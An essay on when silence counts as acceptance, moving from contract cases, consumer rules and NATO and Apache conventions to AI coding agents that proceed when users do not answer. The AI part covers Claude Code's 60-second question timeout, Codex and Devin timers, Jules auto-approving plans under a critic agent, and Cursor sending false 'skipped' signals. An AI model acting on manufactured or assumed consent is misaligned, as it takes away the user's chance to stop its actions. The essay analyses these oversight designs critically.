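Esser separates two situations. When the letter merely repeats what the parties agreed, it is evidence, and the silent recipient can still try to prove it wrong. When the parties had not quite finished their agreement, or the letter departs from what they said, silence itself completes or changes the contract. In a 1952 decision by Germany's Federal Supreme Court, the letter referred to the sender's standard terms, which contained an arbitration clause, but did not include them, and the recipient had never seen them. The court held the recipient to the clause because he did not reply, when he should have objected as a precaution or asked to see the terms.

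Two safeguards limit this rule. The sender must act in good faith, so he cannot add terms that he could not reasonably expect the other party to approve. The rule also excludes order confirmations, in which a seller replies to an order with changed terms, knowing that there is no agreement yet. Silence then counts as refusal. Esser admits that the letter and the order confirmation are hard to tell apart, which is troubling because silence has the opposite effect in each case. Some German commentators wanted the letter to serve only as evidence, because a sender can misuse it to add favourable terms after the bargaining is over.

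### Boots for Moscow

The same issue reached a federal court in New York in 1992 under the UN sales convention, the CISG, which takes account of practices the parties have established between themselves. Chilewich, a New York trading company, was supplying footwear to a Soviet buyer under a contract that required disputes to be arbitrated in Moscow. On 13 March 1990 it signed a memorandum for 250,000 pairs of boots and sent it to Filanto, an Italian manufacturer. The memorandum incorporated the Soviet contract and specifically mentioned arbitration. In May, before Filanto had returned it, Chilewich opened a letter of credit (a bank's undertaking to pay the seller) for $2,595,600. In August, Filanto returned the signed memorandum with a letter accepting only the Soviet contract's sections on packing, shipment and delivery.

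The court held that this objection came too late. According to the summary in Unilex's *Filanto S.p.A. v. Chilewich International Corp* (1992), the companies' extensive earlier dealings gave Filanto a duty to object in good time, especially because it knew that Chilewich had begun to perform. CISG-online's *Filanto, S.p.A. v. Chilewich International Corp* (1992) records that the dispute went to Moscow and that a higher court dismissed an appeal in January 1993.

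The details of the earlier dealings seem to weaken the case for acceptance. In September 1989 Filanto had written to return three signed contracts, and that letter, too, accepted only the sections on packing, shipment and delivery. Chilewich said that it never received the letter. If it did, the earlier dealings showed that Filanto rejected the arbitration clause when it answered, and on the Idaho court's approach it would be strange to read its next silence as agreement to the clause. The New York court's "duty to speak" explains the result, which the older test of what silence meant would not.

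The court did not base its decision on silence alone. Filanto shipped boots, and in June 1991 it relied on another section of the Soviet contract that it had earlier tried to exclude. Chilewich swore that Filanto had conceded the point at a meeting in Paris in September 1990, and Filanto did not deny it. Those facts support the decision much better than the five months without a reply do.

A Swiss court reached a similar result on the smaller point of how to pay outstanding claims. The German seller and Swiss buyer in a textile sale had agreed on this orally, and a letter followed. Perales Viscasillas reports in *Modification and Termination of the Contract* that the court treated the seller's silence as acceptance on grounds of good faith.

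### What the successful claims share

Five features recur in cases where courts treat silence as acceptance. The parties had completed and paid for earlier transactions, which resembled the new one and followed a regular pattern. The other party was visibly relying on the silence, and the silent party had an easy chance to refuse.

| | *Hobbs* | *Ammons* | *Cole* | *Filanto* | *Vogt* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
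| Completed dealings | Four or five paid shipments | Several shipped orders | None mentioned | Extensive | Two seasons, some expenses unpaid |
| Similar to the new one | Same kind of skins | Orders through the same salesman, few details | Not applicable | Footwear for the same Soviet buyer | Same land, different crop |
| Regular pattern | Sent the same way each time | Shipped within a week each time | Not applicable | Unclear on arbitration | Express agreement each time |
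| Visible reliance | Skins left with the company | Buyer expecting shipment | Buyer unable to cancel | Letter of credit | None shown |
| Chance to refuse | Some months | 12 days | About 60 days, weekly visits | Five months | Several conversations |
| Result | Acceptance | Question for a jury | Acceptance | Filanto had to arbitrate | No contract |

Every column includes an easy chance to refuse, even Vogt's, and the nephew in *Felthouse* had nearly eight weeks to write to his uncle again. So an easy chance to refuse cannot be enough by itself to turn silence into acceptance. It is more like a precondition, because it would be unfair to hold anyone to a silence he had no practical way to break.

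Reliance explains the different results better. Hobbs had parted with his skins and Chilewich had committed more than $2.5 million, while Vogt had only planned to grow beans. If Vogt had ploughed and planted while Madden watched, he might have won even without previous dealings, by the same reasoning that applies to the carpenter with the porch.

Previous dealings matter because they can give the silent party notice of how the other side will interpret his silence. New York's highest court described this kind of notice in *Matter of Albrecht Chem. Co. (Anderson Trad. Corp.)*, giving the example of parties "advised and warned" by earlier dealings that others would take inaction as assent. Without such a warning, even conduct that looks like acceptance may not be enough. In *Drucker v. Oppenheimer*, as Williston describes it, one side sent signed drafts of a contract, and the other changed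 some dates, signed, and returned a copy. The first side put the copy in a safe and never answered. The court found no acceptance of the new dates, though Williston doubted the decision.

None of these courts set a minimum number of earlier dealings. Four or five shipments were enough in the eel-skin case. Two seasons were not enough in the bean case, but the Idaho court's reason did not depend on the number. If Vogt and Madden had farmed together for twenty years and expressly agreed to each season, Madden's silence about the twenty-first would have been even weaker evidence of acceptance.

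## Can one party decide that no reply by a deadline means yes?

Vogt and Madden had never agreed what silence between them would mean, so the court worked it out from their earlier dealings. Some businesses try to settle the question in advance by telling people that no reply by a deadline will count as a yes. *Felthouse* suggests that an offeror cannot do this alone, but sellers, employers and banks still try, and courts have not always stopped them.

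### Book clubs

A traditional book club regularly writes to each member to name the next book, then sends the book and bills her unless she refuses in time. This is a negative option, a sales term that lets the seller treat a customer's silence as agreement to buy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has regulated these clubs since 1973. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), a request for public comment, separates them from three other negative options: deliveries that continue until the customer cancels, subscriptions that renew automatically, and free trials that turn into paid ones. Of the four, the clubs come closest to notify-then-act, because the seller names each item and sets a deadline before sending it.

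The text now in force appears in the FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026). Before people join, the club must tell them how to refuse a book, whether they have to buy a minimum number, and that they can cancel once they have done so. It must also tell them whether postage costs extra, how often notices will come, and the most they will get in a year. Finally, it must say that members will have at least ten days to refuse, and that if a notice comes too late for that, the club will give credit for the returned book and pay the return postage.

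Each notice must name the book, say that it will come unless the member refuses, and include a form for refusing. If the form has to reach the club by the deadline, the club must send the notice at least 20 days ahead. If the member only has to post the form by then, 15 days are enough. If each letter takes five days to arrive, both periods leave the member ten days to decide. The club can also set a posting deadline at least ten days after the notice arrives. Whichever method it uses, the member must have ten days.

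Suppose the notice arrives on 14 March with a deadline of 21 March, and a $30 book follows. If she sends it back, the club must credit her $30 and pay the postage. The same applies if she refused on time but the club sent the book anyway, or if her form arrived late but was postmarked at least three days before the deadline. A club that knows she is in one of these situations must tell her she can return the book.

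So the club bears the risk of slow post in both directions, but the member bears the risk of not opening her letters. The ten days start when the notice arrives, so a member who is abroad for two weeks can miss the whole period and still owe $30.

A member's silence accepts only the book named in the notice, since the club may not send a substitute without her express consent. If she has bought her minimum and cancels in writing, she can return the next book at the club's expense. Anything the club sends after that counts as unordered goods, which she may keep as a gift.

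The rule defines a subscriber as someone who has agreed to the plan's benefits and obligations. Because she expressly agreed at sign-up, each later silence counts as acceptance, much as the whip company's silence did after it had paid for four or five shipments. This is close to the possibility that Peter Gibson LJ left open in *Selectmove*, except that the club wrote the term and the subscriber accepted it.

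Without that first yes, the seller cannot treat silence as acceptance, just as the uncle in *Felthouse* could not. On 1 January 1995, Canadian cable companies added a package of specialty channels to their customers' line-ups and billed for it by default (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*). Canada passed a law against the practice in 1999.

### The attempt to extend the rule

In 2024, FTC staff estimated that the book-club rule covered only 25 sellers. Most subscriptions now renew without a notice naming each purchase, so the rule doesn't cover them. Complaints to the FTC about negative options rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025.

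In October 2024 the FTC extended the rule to every kind of negative option in every medium. The amendments barred sellers from misrepresenting material facts and required them to disclose the important terms before taking billing details. Sellers also had to provide a simple way to cancel and get the customer's express informed consent to the negative option separately from the rest of the purchase. The separate consent was the biggest change in how the rule treated silence. A customer can click "buy" without noticing that she has also agreed to let future silence count as an order, and the amendments would have made the seller ask her about that separately.

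Industry groups challenged the amendments, and on 8 July 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck them down in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. FTC*, six days before the final compliance date. The court ruled on procedural grounds because the FTC had skipped a preliminary regulatory analysis that, as Rijo explains, the law requires for rules with an economic effect above $100 million. The judges wrote that they "certainly do not endorse" unfair and deceptive negative options, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated by Federal Appeals Court* (2025).

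On 12 February 2026 the FTC put the old text back into the federal regulations. On 13 March it asked the public whether it should write new provisions, possibly reusing parts of the ones the court had struck down. New York City has since introduced its own rule, in effect from 1 October 2026, which requires subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

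American subscribers have some protection in the meantime. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires online sellers to get express informed consent before charging anyone through a negative option. Rijo reports that Visa also makes sellers send a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge after a free trial, and that Mastercard's notice window is three to seven days.

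### Thirty days to opt out

Employers and sellers also use deadlines to introduce arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has ruled both ways on whether silence counts as accepting one.

*Circuit City Stores, Inc. v. Najd* (Ninth Circuit, 2002) involved Monir Najd, who had worked for the electronics retailer Circuit City since 1985. In 1995 the company gave staff a packet containing an arbitration agreement, which they could opt out of by sending a form to headquarters within 30 days. Najd signed an acknowledgment that he had received the packet and did not opt out. After losing his job in 1998, he sued, alleging harassment over his ethnicity, and argued that he had never agreed to arbitrate.

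The judges began with the usual rule that silence is not acceptance, but held that Najd was bound because, in these circumstances, "inaction is indistinguishable from overt acceptance". The acknowledgment he signed explained how to opt out and what not doing so would mean. The packet invited him to consult a lawyer, and the company had made clear that opting out would not affect his job.

Fifteen years later, in the Ninth Circuit's *Norcia v. Samsung Telecommunications* (2017), Norcia had bought a Galaxy S4 phone and sued Samsung over claims about its performance. Samsung pointed to a warranty brochure in the phone's box, which contained an arbitration clause and gave him 30 days to opt out. Norcia had left the box in the shop and taken only the phone, charger and headphones. The court held that he had not agreed to anything in the brochure because he had neither signed it nor otherwise shown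 acceptance.

Both men had 30 days to opt out without penalty, so neither the length of the window nor the ease of refusing explains the different results. Najd had signed a paper that described the effect of his silence, and his employer had asked him to review it as part of his work, so the employer could be sure he had heard of the proposal. Samsung could not be sure of this for Norcia, and the coffee assistant cannot be sure of it for a manager who was in a meeting all afternoon.

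Still, *Najd* is hard to square with *Felthouse*. Najd's signature proved that he had received the packet, but he never agreed that his silence would count. The uncle's letter in *Felthouse* had also explained clearly what the nephew's silence would do. In effect, the judges in *Najd* treated proof of knowledge as agreement. They relied on a California exception for circumstances that put someone "under a duty to act or be bound", but it is not obvious where such a duty came from, apart from the employment relationship. Because Montana law governed, the Ninth Circuit refused in 2021 to follow *Najd* in the case of LaFountaine, a Montana employee who had kept working after her employer proposed arbitration. She had already worked there for six months, so continuing to work did not show that she had agreed.

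Even within California, *Najd* now looks narrow. In *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc.* (2026), an unpublished Ninth Circuit decision that does not set a precedent, the employer had emailed Scott Rickes four times in 2019 about an arbitration agreement and given him 45 days to opt out, a longer window and more reminders than Najd had. But the company had no record that Rickes had opened any of the emails or clicked the link, and he stated that he got a lot of work email and had never seen the agreement. The court held that continuing to work after the 45 days was not assent.

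Sometimes the deadline passes before the person has seen the terms. In the Ninth Circuit's *Knutson v. Sirius XM Radio Inc* (2014), a man bought a Toyota that came with a trial of satellite radio, activated on 7 November 2011. The customer agreement said he accepted its terms, including arbitration, unless he cancelled within three business days. It reached him in the post around 12 December, about a month after the deadline. The court held that he had not agreed to arbitrate.

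An employer can also time a deadline so that silence helps it in an existing dispute. In the Ninth Circuit's *Avery v. TEKsystems, Inc* (2026), recruiters were bringing a class action against their employer when it introduced an arbitration agreement. Anyone who wanted to stay in the lawsuit had to sign and return a form by 9 January 2024, and the employer's email told staff not to share it. Only 23% sent the form in time, according to CDF Labor Law (2026), an employment law firm. The courts refused to enforce the agreement, using their power to control misleading messages to members of a class action. It would be reckless to assume that all of the other 77% were happy to arbitrate, though some may have been, because staying silent meant giving up a claim already in court.

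### The bank's two months

German merchants can be bound if they ignore a confirmation letter for a few days, but German courts have protected consumers much more. On 27 April 2021 the Federal Supreme Court (BGH, 2021) ruled on the standard terms of Postbank, part of Deutsche Bank, in a case brought by a federation of consumer organisations.

Postbank could propose changes to its terms, or to regular fees such as those for keeping an account, at least two months before they took effect. A customer who did not refuse by that date counted as having agreed. The bank had to point this out in its notice, and the customer could instead close the affected contract immediately for free.

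Customers had two months to reply, six times as long as a book club member gets, and they had accepted the clause when they opened their accounts. The clause also followed section 675g of the German Civil Code, which lets payment providers and customers agree to this arrangement and is reprinted in the BGH's press release, *Zur Unwirksamkeit von Klauseln, die die Zustimmung des Kunden bei einer Änderung* (2021). The lower courts in Cologne had therefore dismissed the claim.

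In the meantime, the EU Court of Justice had ruled on a similar clause in a case that an Austrian consumer association brought against DenizBank (C-287/19, 11 November 2020). It held that EU payments law lets a bank and its customer agree that silence counts as consent, but that EU law on unfair contract terms still applies when the customer is a consumer. The German judges read section 675g the same way, so they could consider whether Postbank's clause was fair.

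The judges ruled against the bank's clause, mainly because it had no limits. It covered the whole relationship with the customer, including savings and securities, and any change to it. The customer had to act to stop a change, and if she did nothing, the change took effect whatever her reason. The judgment lists lethargy, lack of interest, intellectual overload, helplessness, illness and actual agreement as possible reasons. The judges thought the clause in effect let the bank change the contract on its own, especially when customers were less capable.

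Postbank and its supporters argued that the bank could only propose changes, but the judges looked at what would happen in practice to customers who did not respond. The bank's side also pointed to the right to leave and to later review by courts. The right to leave was of little use to a customer who wanted to keep her account, and courts could review some changes but generally not the main price or service, which mattered most to her. The judges accepted that the bank had a legitimate need for simple administration, but said a narrower clause could meet it. Silence may therefore still be enough to approve some changes, though the judges did not list which ones.

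In November 2024 the BGH held that a savings bank had to refund account fees it had introduced through a clause treating silence as consent, although the customer had paid for years without objecting (Bonheur and Kamprolf, *Bundesgerichtshof entscheidet über die Erstattung von Bankgebühren*). Silence still has some effect under the savings banks' terms, since a customer who does not object to a balance statement within six weeks acknowledges the balance. But this does not validate the fee. The BGH (2025) later held that the customer's claim for a refund arises when the customer acknowledges the balance.

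In *Einführung eines AGB-Anpassungsverfahrens* (2024), the Bundesverband deutscher Banken asks for a law that would let banks rely on consent by silence again when a change is not substantial. This entry in the German parliament's lobbying register was still current in June 2026.

Asking for an express yes has problems too. Ben (2026) reports in *Online-Banking* that, according to a consumer organisation suing the savings bank in Zwickau, customers who logged in to online banking saw a pop-up offering "agree" or "agree later" to new terms. A customer with a bill to pay may well click "agree" just to get to her account. Unlike silence, her click proves that she saw the message, but it is hardly better evidence that she approves of the terms.

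### Data protection

EU data protection law is stricter than contract law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent to the use of personal data requires a statement or a clear affirmative action. Recital 32, which explains the definition of consent, rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes.

The EU Court of Justice applied this idea in *Planet49* (C-673/17) in October 2019. A company running an online lottery had shown entrants a pre-ticked box that allowed it to store cookies on their devices to track them for advertising, though they could untick it. The judges held that leaving the tick in place was not consent, because nobody could tell whether a particular user had agreed or had even noticed the box. The contract cases raise the same worry about ambiguity, but under the GDPR a company cannot remove it with a clearer notice or a longer deadline.

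Companies can still use some data without asking. One legal ground is the company's own legitimate interests, which gives people a right to object. If nobody objects, the processing continues, much as it would under a negative option. But the company cannot say those people agreed, and it must be able to show that its interests justify the processing. This distinction between not objecting and consenting seems useful outside data protection too.

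### Conventions that members adopt for themselves

NATO makes decisions by consensus, without a vote, and meeting about every text would be slow. Under its silence procedure, the Secretary General or a committee chair circulates a draft decision with a deadline based on the urgency of the matter. If no member country objects by then, the decision stands. If one "breaks silence" by objecting, the draft fails in that form and the allies have to negotiate.

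On 6 February 2003, with a war in Iraq approaching, NATO Secretary General George Robertson announced that planning for the defence of Turkey would go ahead unless an ally objected by the morning of 10 February. One objection was enough to stop the decision, and France and Belgium both objected before the deadline, with Germany's support. The allies instead settled the matter on 16 February in the Defence Planning Committee, in which France did not take part.

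The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software projects, has a similar convention called lazy consensus. A contributor announces a plan on the project's mailing list and goes ahead if nobody objects within a set time, typically at least 72 hours. Contributors are often volunteers in different time zones, and three days give most of them a chance to read their email. Anyone with a vote on the project can veto a code change, but must give a technical reason.

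Apache requires more explicit approval when a mistake would be harder to undo. In some projects, developers change the code first and others can veto the change afterwards, which resembles act-then-tell. That works because the software keeps every earlier version, so they can reverse the change. A new release is harder to undo because users will download it, so silence is not enough to approve one. It needs at least three votes in favour from the project's management committee, and more votes for than against.

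In both organisations, silence counts only as a lack of objection. A government that dislikes a draft but does not want to block it can stay silent without being misread, and so can an Apache developer who does not care how a colleague fixes a bug. This removes the need to tell agreement from indifference, which was the hardest part of interpreting the office manager's silence. It does not help a member who never saw the notice. NATO deals with that by having permanent delegations whose staff read the drafts, and Apache mostly by making code changes reversible.

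### Who made the rule, and what a missed notice costs

| Arrangement | Who set the convention | Did the silent party agree to it first? | Time to refuse | Cost of missing the notice | Did silence count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book club | Seller, within FTC limits | Yes, at sign-up | 10 days or more | One book | Yes |
| *Najd* | Employer | No, but he signed for the notice | 30 days | The right to sue in court | Yes |
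| *Norcia* | Seller | No | 30 days | The right to sue in court | No |
| *Rickes* | Employer | No | 45 days | The right to sue in court | No |
| Postbank | Bank | Yes, in standard terms | 2 months | Any change to terms or regular fees | No |
| NATO | The members | Yes | Varies with urgency | A decision the country might have blocked | Yes |
| Apache code change | The contributors | Yes, by joining in | Usually 72 hours | A change that others can reverse | Yes |

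Giving people longer to reply did not make their silence count as consent. The Postbank customers' silence did not count even though they had the longest fixed window of all, whereas Apache developers' silence counts after about three days.

Agreeing beforehand that silence will mean yes helps, but it was not essential in *Najd*, and Postbank's clause was invalid despite it. How specific the earlier agreement was seems to matter more than whether there was one. A book club member agrees to receive a named product at known intervals unless she refuses it. A Postbank customer who signed the standard terms had agreed that her silence could change almost anything, so she could not have known what she was agreeing to.

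It also matters whether the party that wrote the convention will ever be the silent one. Each NATO country sometimes wants a draft to pass and sometimes wants to stop one, and an Apache developer who proposes a change on Monday may be reviewing someone else's on Thursday, so they have good reason to choose a deadline that is fair to both sides. A book club never receives its own notices, and Postbank did not risk losing money by missing one of the letters it sent. This may be why the law sets a minimum notice period for book clubs, while NATO and Apache can be left to choose their own.

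The more someone stands to lose by missing a notice, the less even a fair convention can justify treating silence as acceptance. An unwanted book costs $30, and a code change takes a few minutes to reverse. The right to sue an employer is worth much more, and it is hard to recover once a court has enforced the arbitration clause. By this measure *Najd* is the outlier in the table, because the employee lost something valuable under a convention that his employer wrote and he had never accepted. Only the signed acknowledgment separates his case from *Rickes*, so the result depends heavily on how much one thinks a signature for a packet of papers can prove.

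## How do AI agents that act unless stopped work today?

Devin, an AI agent that writes software, by default gives its user 30 seconds to comment on a plan before it starts work, according to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*. By comparison, Apache developers usually have 72 hours to object to a colleague's change. Many of the best-documented products that act unless stopped are coding tools. Programmers give them jobs that can take hours, and a tool that stops to ask a question at 1 pm may sit idle until the programmer gets out of a meeting at 4.

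### From proposal to action

An AI agent of this kind combines a language model, which reads and writes text, with an ordinary program that does things on a computer. To read a file or send a message, the model writes a request, called a tool call, in a fixed format. The program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another request, and so on until the job ends.

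In the coffee example, the model chooses an order and writes a tool call to announce it. The program then posts the notice in the manager's chat and starts a timer, which runs whether or not she is looking at the screen.

The program checks for an objection until 5 pm, but only in the places its developers thought of. If the manager clicks "no" under the message, the program cancels the order. If she tells a colleague in the corridor that the office already has too much coffee, the order goes through. If she stops halfway through typing a reply to answer her phone, the outcome depends on whether the developers made typing stop the countdown.

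If the manager hasn't replied when the window closes, the program applies its default. For a simple order, the model doesn't need to do anything more. If the notice asked which of three coffees to buy, somebody still has to pick one, so the program may send the model a message in place of the manager's answer and let the model choose.

The wording of that message matters because the model has no other way of learning what happened, including whether the user was there. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that Claude asks for input in two situations: when it needs permission to use a tool, for example to delete files, and when it has a clarifying question. In both, the work pauses until the developer's application returns a response. As far as the model can tell, that response is what the user did.

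### Claude Code's sixty seconds

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for programming. Its AskUserQuestion tool shows the user a multiple-choice question during a task, and until July 2026 it waited indefinitely for an answer.

On 1 July 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.198, in which the tool waited only 60 seconds for a response. NoCode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026) summarises the findings that the developer Olaf Alders published on 17 July after taking the released program apart. After a minute without a response, the program sent the model a message that there had been no answer, that "the user may be away from keyboard", and that it should proceed "using your best judgment based on the context so far".

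The countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, so for the first 40 the question looked like one with no time limit. If someone answered part of a longer question and stepped away, Claude Code submitted the unfinished answer and the model guessed the rest. The timer did not apply to permission prompts, which request approval to run a particular command, or to requests to approve a plan, so both stayed open until the user responded.

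Anthropic did not mention the timer in the 30 entries of that version's release notes or the 24 for the next version. On 2 July a user, Aleksey Nogin, reported the behaviour as issue 73125 on the code-sharing site GitHub. Within an hour a commenter had found an undocumented setting that controlled the timeout. The report received 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments.

Anthropic reversed the change about two days after the report. According to the release notes for version 2.1.200, questions "no longer auto-continue by default" and users can opt in to a timeout. *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) lists the choices as 60 seconds, 5 minutes, 10 minutes or never, with never as the default. By this account, Claude Code now takes whichever option is pre-selected in the dialog when time runs out, whereas the message in 2.1.198 left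 the choice to the model's judgment.

Claude Code reads the new setting only from a user's personal settings file, so a team can't switch the timer on for its members through a shared project. Each user therefore decides what happens when they don't respond. The Postbank customers and Claude Code's users on 1 July did not have that choice.

Timonweb's *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (9 July 2026) complains that the timer let Claude Code answer its own questions three times in one day while the programmer using it was still thinking about them. Anthropic had already reversed the timer in version 2.1.200, so the programmer was presumably running an older version.

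### The developer and his critics

Thariq Shihipar, the Claude Code team member who built the question tool, apologised on the programmers' forum Hacker News. He said users had complained that long jobs stopped unexpectedly on unanswered questions, and that colleagues who tried the timer had liked it. He accepted that the timer should have been opt-in and mentioned in the release notes. He wrote that he "did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate", though some users had come to treat it as one.

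Nobody in the discussion seriously disputed the problem he was trying to solve. Alders himself replied that he had left Claude Code with what he hoped was an hours-long job and returned to find that it had asked him a question early on and then done nothing.

The critics' best argument concerned users who had turned off permission prompts so that Claude Code could work unattended. Some run it with a flag that skips the prompts, and others approve certain commands in advance, such as the one that deploys new software. Exempting permission prompts from the timer did not protect these users, because no prompt would appear. The question was their last chance to stop an action, and the timer removed that chance without notice.

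Other objections on Hacker News were about the one-minute limit. One user looked up the answer in documentation on a second screen, then turned back to find that Claude Code had continued without an answer. Another pointed out that the same tool handled questions about authorisation, missing information and preference, and argued that these should not share a time limit. That seems right, because a guess does little harm when the user has no strong view on a file's name, but a model can't use its own judgment to work out which of two databases holds the real customer records.

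A few commenters defended the timer. One thought it the right default, since the tool was not a permission gate and users could correct the result later. Another argued that nobody should rely on the model choosing to ask a question to protect them from disaster, and that limits on an AI agent should come from outside it. This is good advice, because the model may fail to ask, but it is less convincing as a defence of the release. Every earlier question had waited for an answer, so users had learned that not answering meant "not yet". In the terms of the eel-skin case, there was a course of dealing between the users and the tool, and Anthropic changed what silence meant without notice.

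Alders remained uneasy after the reversal because the program still contains the timer's code, and changing the default would bring the timer back. The worry is fair, although the default for almost any setting could be changed in the same way.

On 6 November, Anthropic (2026) added another way to deal with stalled work, an optional setting that immediately refuses any tool call that would have waited on a permission prompt. The AI agent then carries on without that call. On 9 November, Anthropic also made the question tool reject answers that set an undocumented timeout field when they come from other programs, in sessions those programs run.

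### A timer that the model sets

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a tool for asking the user questions, which OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes as experimental and meant for one to three short questions. According to *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a guide by staff at the software company Aident writing under a pen name, a question can include an optional time limit in milliseconds. If it does, the program may settle the question itself when the time runs out. The guide covers the common case, in which a question in Codex's planning mode is answered automatically after 60 seconds.

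The model fills in the field when it writes the question, so the same system decides what to ask, which answers to offer, and whether the user has a deadline.

As of 31 July 2026, Codex had no built-in way to turn the timer off, and a request for one was still open on OpenAI's issue tracker. Mercer offers two workarounds. Users can give Codex a standing instruction never to add the field, which stopped the countdown for some people but not others, or install a short script that deletes the field from each question before it reaches the program. The script is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model following an instruction, though an update to Codex could break it. According to a commenter in the discussion that Thariq joined, some users made their own copy of Codex, much of which is open source, and added a way to turn the timer off.

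OpenAI reworked these questions in September. *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a new tool for asking the user structured questions in the middle of a task. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in version 0.154 new questions appear collapsed with a countdown, which clears once the user opens the editor or types. A user at her desk can therefore stop the countdown and think for as long as she likes. This helps less when she is away, because she would need a setting she could change beforehand.

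### Plans on a timer

Devin and Google's Jules put the timer on a whole plan instead of on single questions. When a user gives Devin a task, it searches her code and reports the relevant files, its first findings and any questions about how to do the task. It then usually proposes a detailed plan, with links to the code it relies on. If she gives no feedback within 30 seconds, it starts work. She can change the delay in the settings, or click "Wait for my approval" to make Devin wait on a particular task.

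Cognition, the company behind Devin, recommends reviewing plans, particularly for complex tasks and unfamiliar code. It also warns that Devin's first search may miss very recent changes, though Devin can look more closely later in planning. A user who had changed an important file that morning might need to follow several links to notice that the plan was out of date. In 30 seconds, someone reading 240 words a minute can read about 120 words if she follows no links. She therefore has to ask for more time to review the plans for which Cognition most recommends a review.

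Jules also shows a plan before it writes any code. The user can expand each step, suggest changes in a chat box, and click to approve. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* says that if she navigates away, Jules will "eventually auto-approve the plan" on a timer. It adds that there is "no need to babysit" but doesn't give the timer's length.

Google treats the user's leaving the page as approval of Jules's plan. Silence is hardest to interpret in this situation, because she may have closed the window before the plan appeared. In the design's favour, she gave Jules the task herself, so the plan is at least an attempt at something she asked for.

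In January 2026 Google added a second AI agent, the Planning Critic, to check these cases. Before Jules runs any code, the critic reviews and revises every plan that needs no human intervention. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. If that is a relative figure, as the wording suggests, a 20% failure rate would fall to about 18%.

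The critic may catch a plan that would break the program, but it is poorly placed to catch one that works but isn't what the user had in mind, since it has no more access to her wishes than Jules does. Review by a second AI agent can reduce the harm from a missed notice, but it doesn't replace the user's approval.

### Buying at a preset price

Amazon's Auto Buy comes closest to the office coffee order. It began in Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, which is now part of Alexa for Shopping. A shopper types something like "Buy these headphones for me when they're 30% off" on a product's page. The assistant asks her to confirm the price and tick a box labelled "Auto Buy", according to Modern Retail's *Amazon's shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*. When the price falls far enough, the assistant places the order with her default payment method. She has 24 hours to cancel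 before the item ships, according to the fine print Modern Retail saw and Techlicious's account of Amazon's FAQ. She can also switch Auto Buy off in her list of price alerts before the order is placed, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*.

The agent makes the purchase first and then gives the shopper 24 hours to undo it, so this is act-then-tell. Her silence during those 24 hours matters little, because she has already named the product and the price and ticked the box. Book club members also agree in advance, but the club picks the book. The window protects the shopper if something has changed since she made the request. For example, if she bought the same headphones in a shop last week and forgot about the request, she has a day to notice.

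For routine restocking, the same assistant fills the cart but does not complete the purchase. Under Scheduled Actions, it can add pet food or paper towels to a shopper's cart every month, after which, Amazon says, "all you have to do is review and check out". If she does nothing, the goods stay in the cart and she pays nothing. Amazon therefore lets the assistant complete a purchase when the shopper has fixed the item and the price, but makes it stop at the cart when it has picked the products itself.

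| Product | What the user sees | Time to respond | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | A plan for a coding task | 30 seconds by default, adjustable | Devin starts work on the plan |
| Jules | A step-by-step plan | A timer, if she navigates away | Jules approves the plan, and a second AI agent reviews it |
| Codex | One to three short questions | Often 60 seconds, if the question carries a timer | Codex settles the question itself |
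| Claude Code 2.1.198 | A multiple-choice question | 60 seconds | The model uses its own judgment |
| Claude Code from 2.1.200 | A multiple-choice question | No limit, unless she sets one | It waits, or takes the pre-selected option if she set a timer |
| Amazon Auto Buy | An order on terms she set earlier | 24 hours after the order | The order ships |
| Amazon Scheduled Actions | Goods in her cart | No limit | Nobody buys anything |

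### Silence that arrives as a skip

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The agent can ask the user questions through a tool with a Skip button. In April 2026 a user found that the tool sometimes sent the model the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have" when nobody had pressed Skip (Baillie 2026, *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*).

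Baillie tested this by leaving eight sets of questions unanswered over about 15 hours. The model received the skip message every time, after delays of 18 minutes to more than three hours. An earlier skip message, sent overnight, had come after only 44 seconds. The same pair of questions was skipped after 18 minutes in one run and 2 hours 20 minutes in the other. At least once, the message went out while Baillie was typing answers, and the answers never reached the model.

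Cursor's staff confirmed the fault. When the connection between the editor and the company's servers sat idle too long and dropped, the open question returned an empty result, which the program turned into the skip message. The waiting times varied so much because nobody had chosen them. In another thread, *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a staff member described the timeout as a default that suited most users, but conceded that users could not adjust it and that the model received it as a skip. Cursor may have had both a deliberate timeout and an accidental one, or its staff may have understood the same behaviour differently.

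The false skip is worse than a short window. Someone who clicks Skip has seen the question and decided to let the AI agent continue without her answer. The objective test relies on outward signs like that click, but here the program produced the sign itself. Claude Code's message in July at least included a warning that the user might be away, which gave a cautious model, or one instructed to stop in that case, a reason to stop. A model that reads "skipped by the user" has no reason to be careful, even if the question was whether to delete files.

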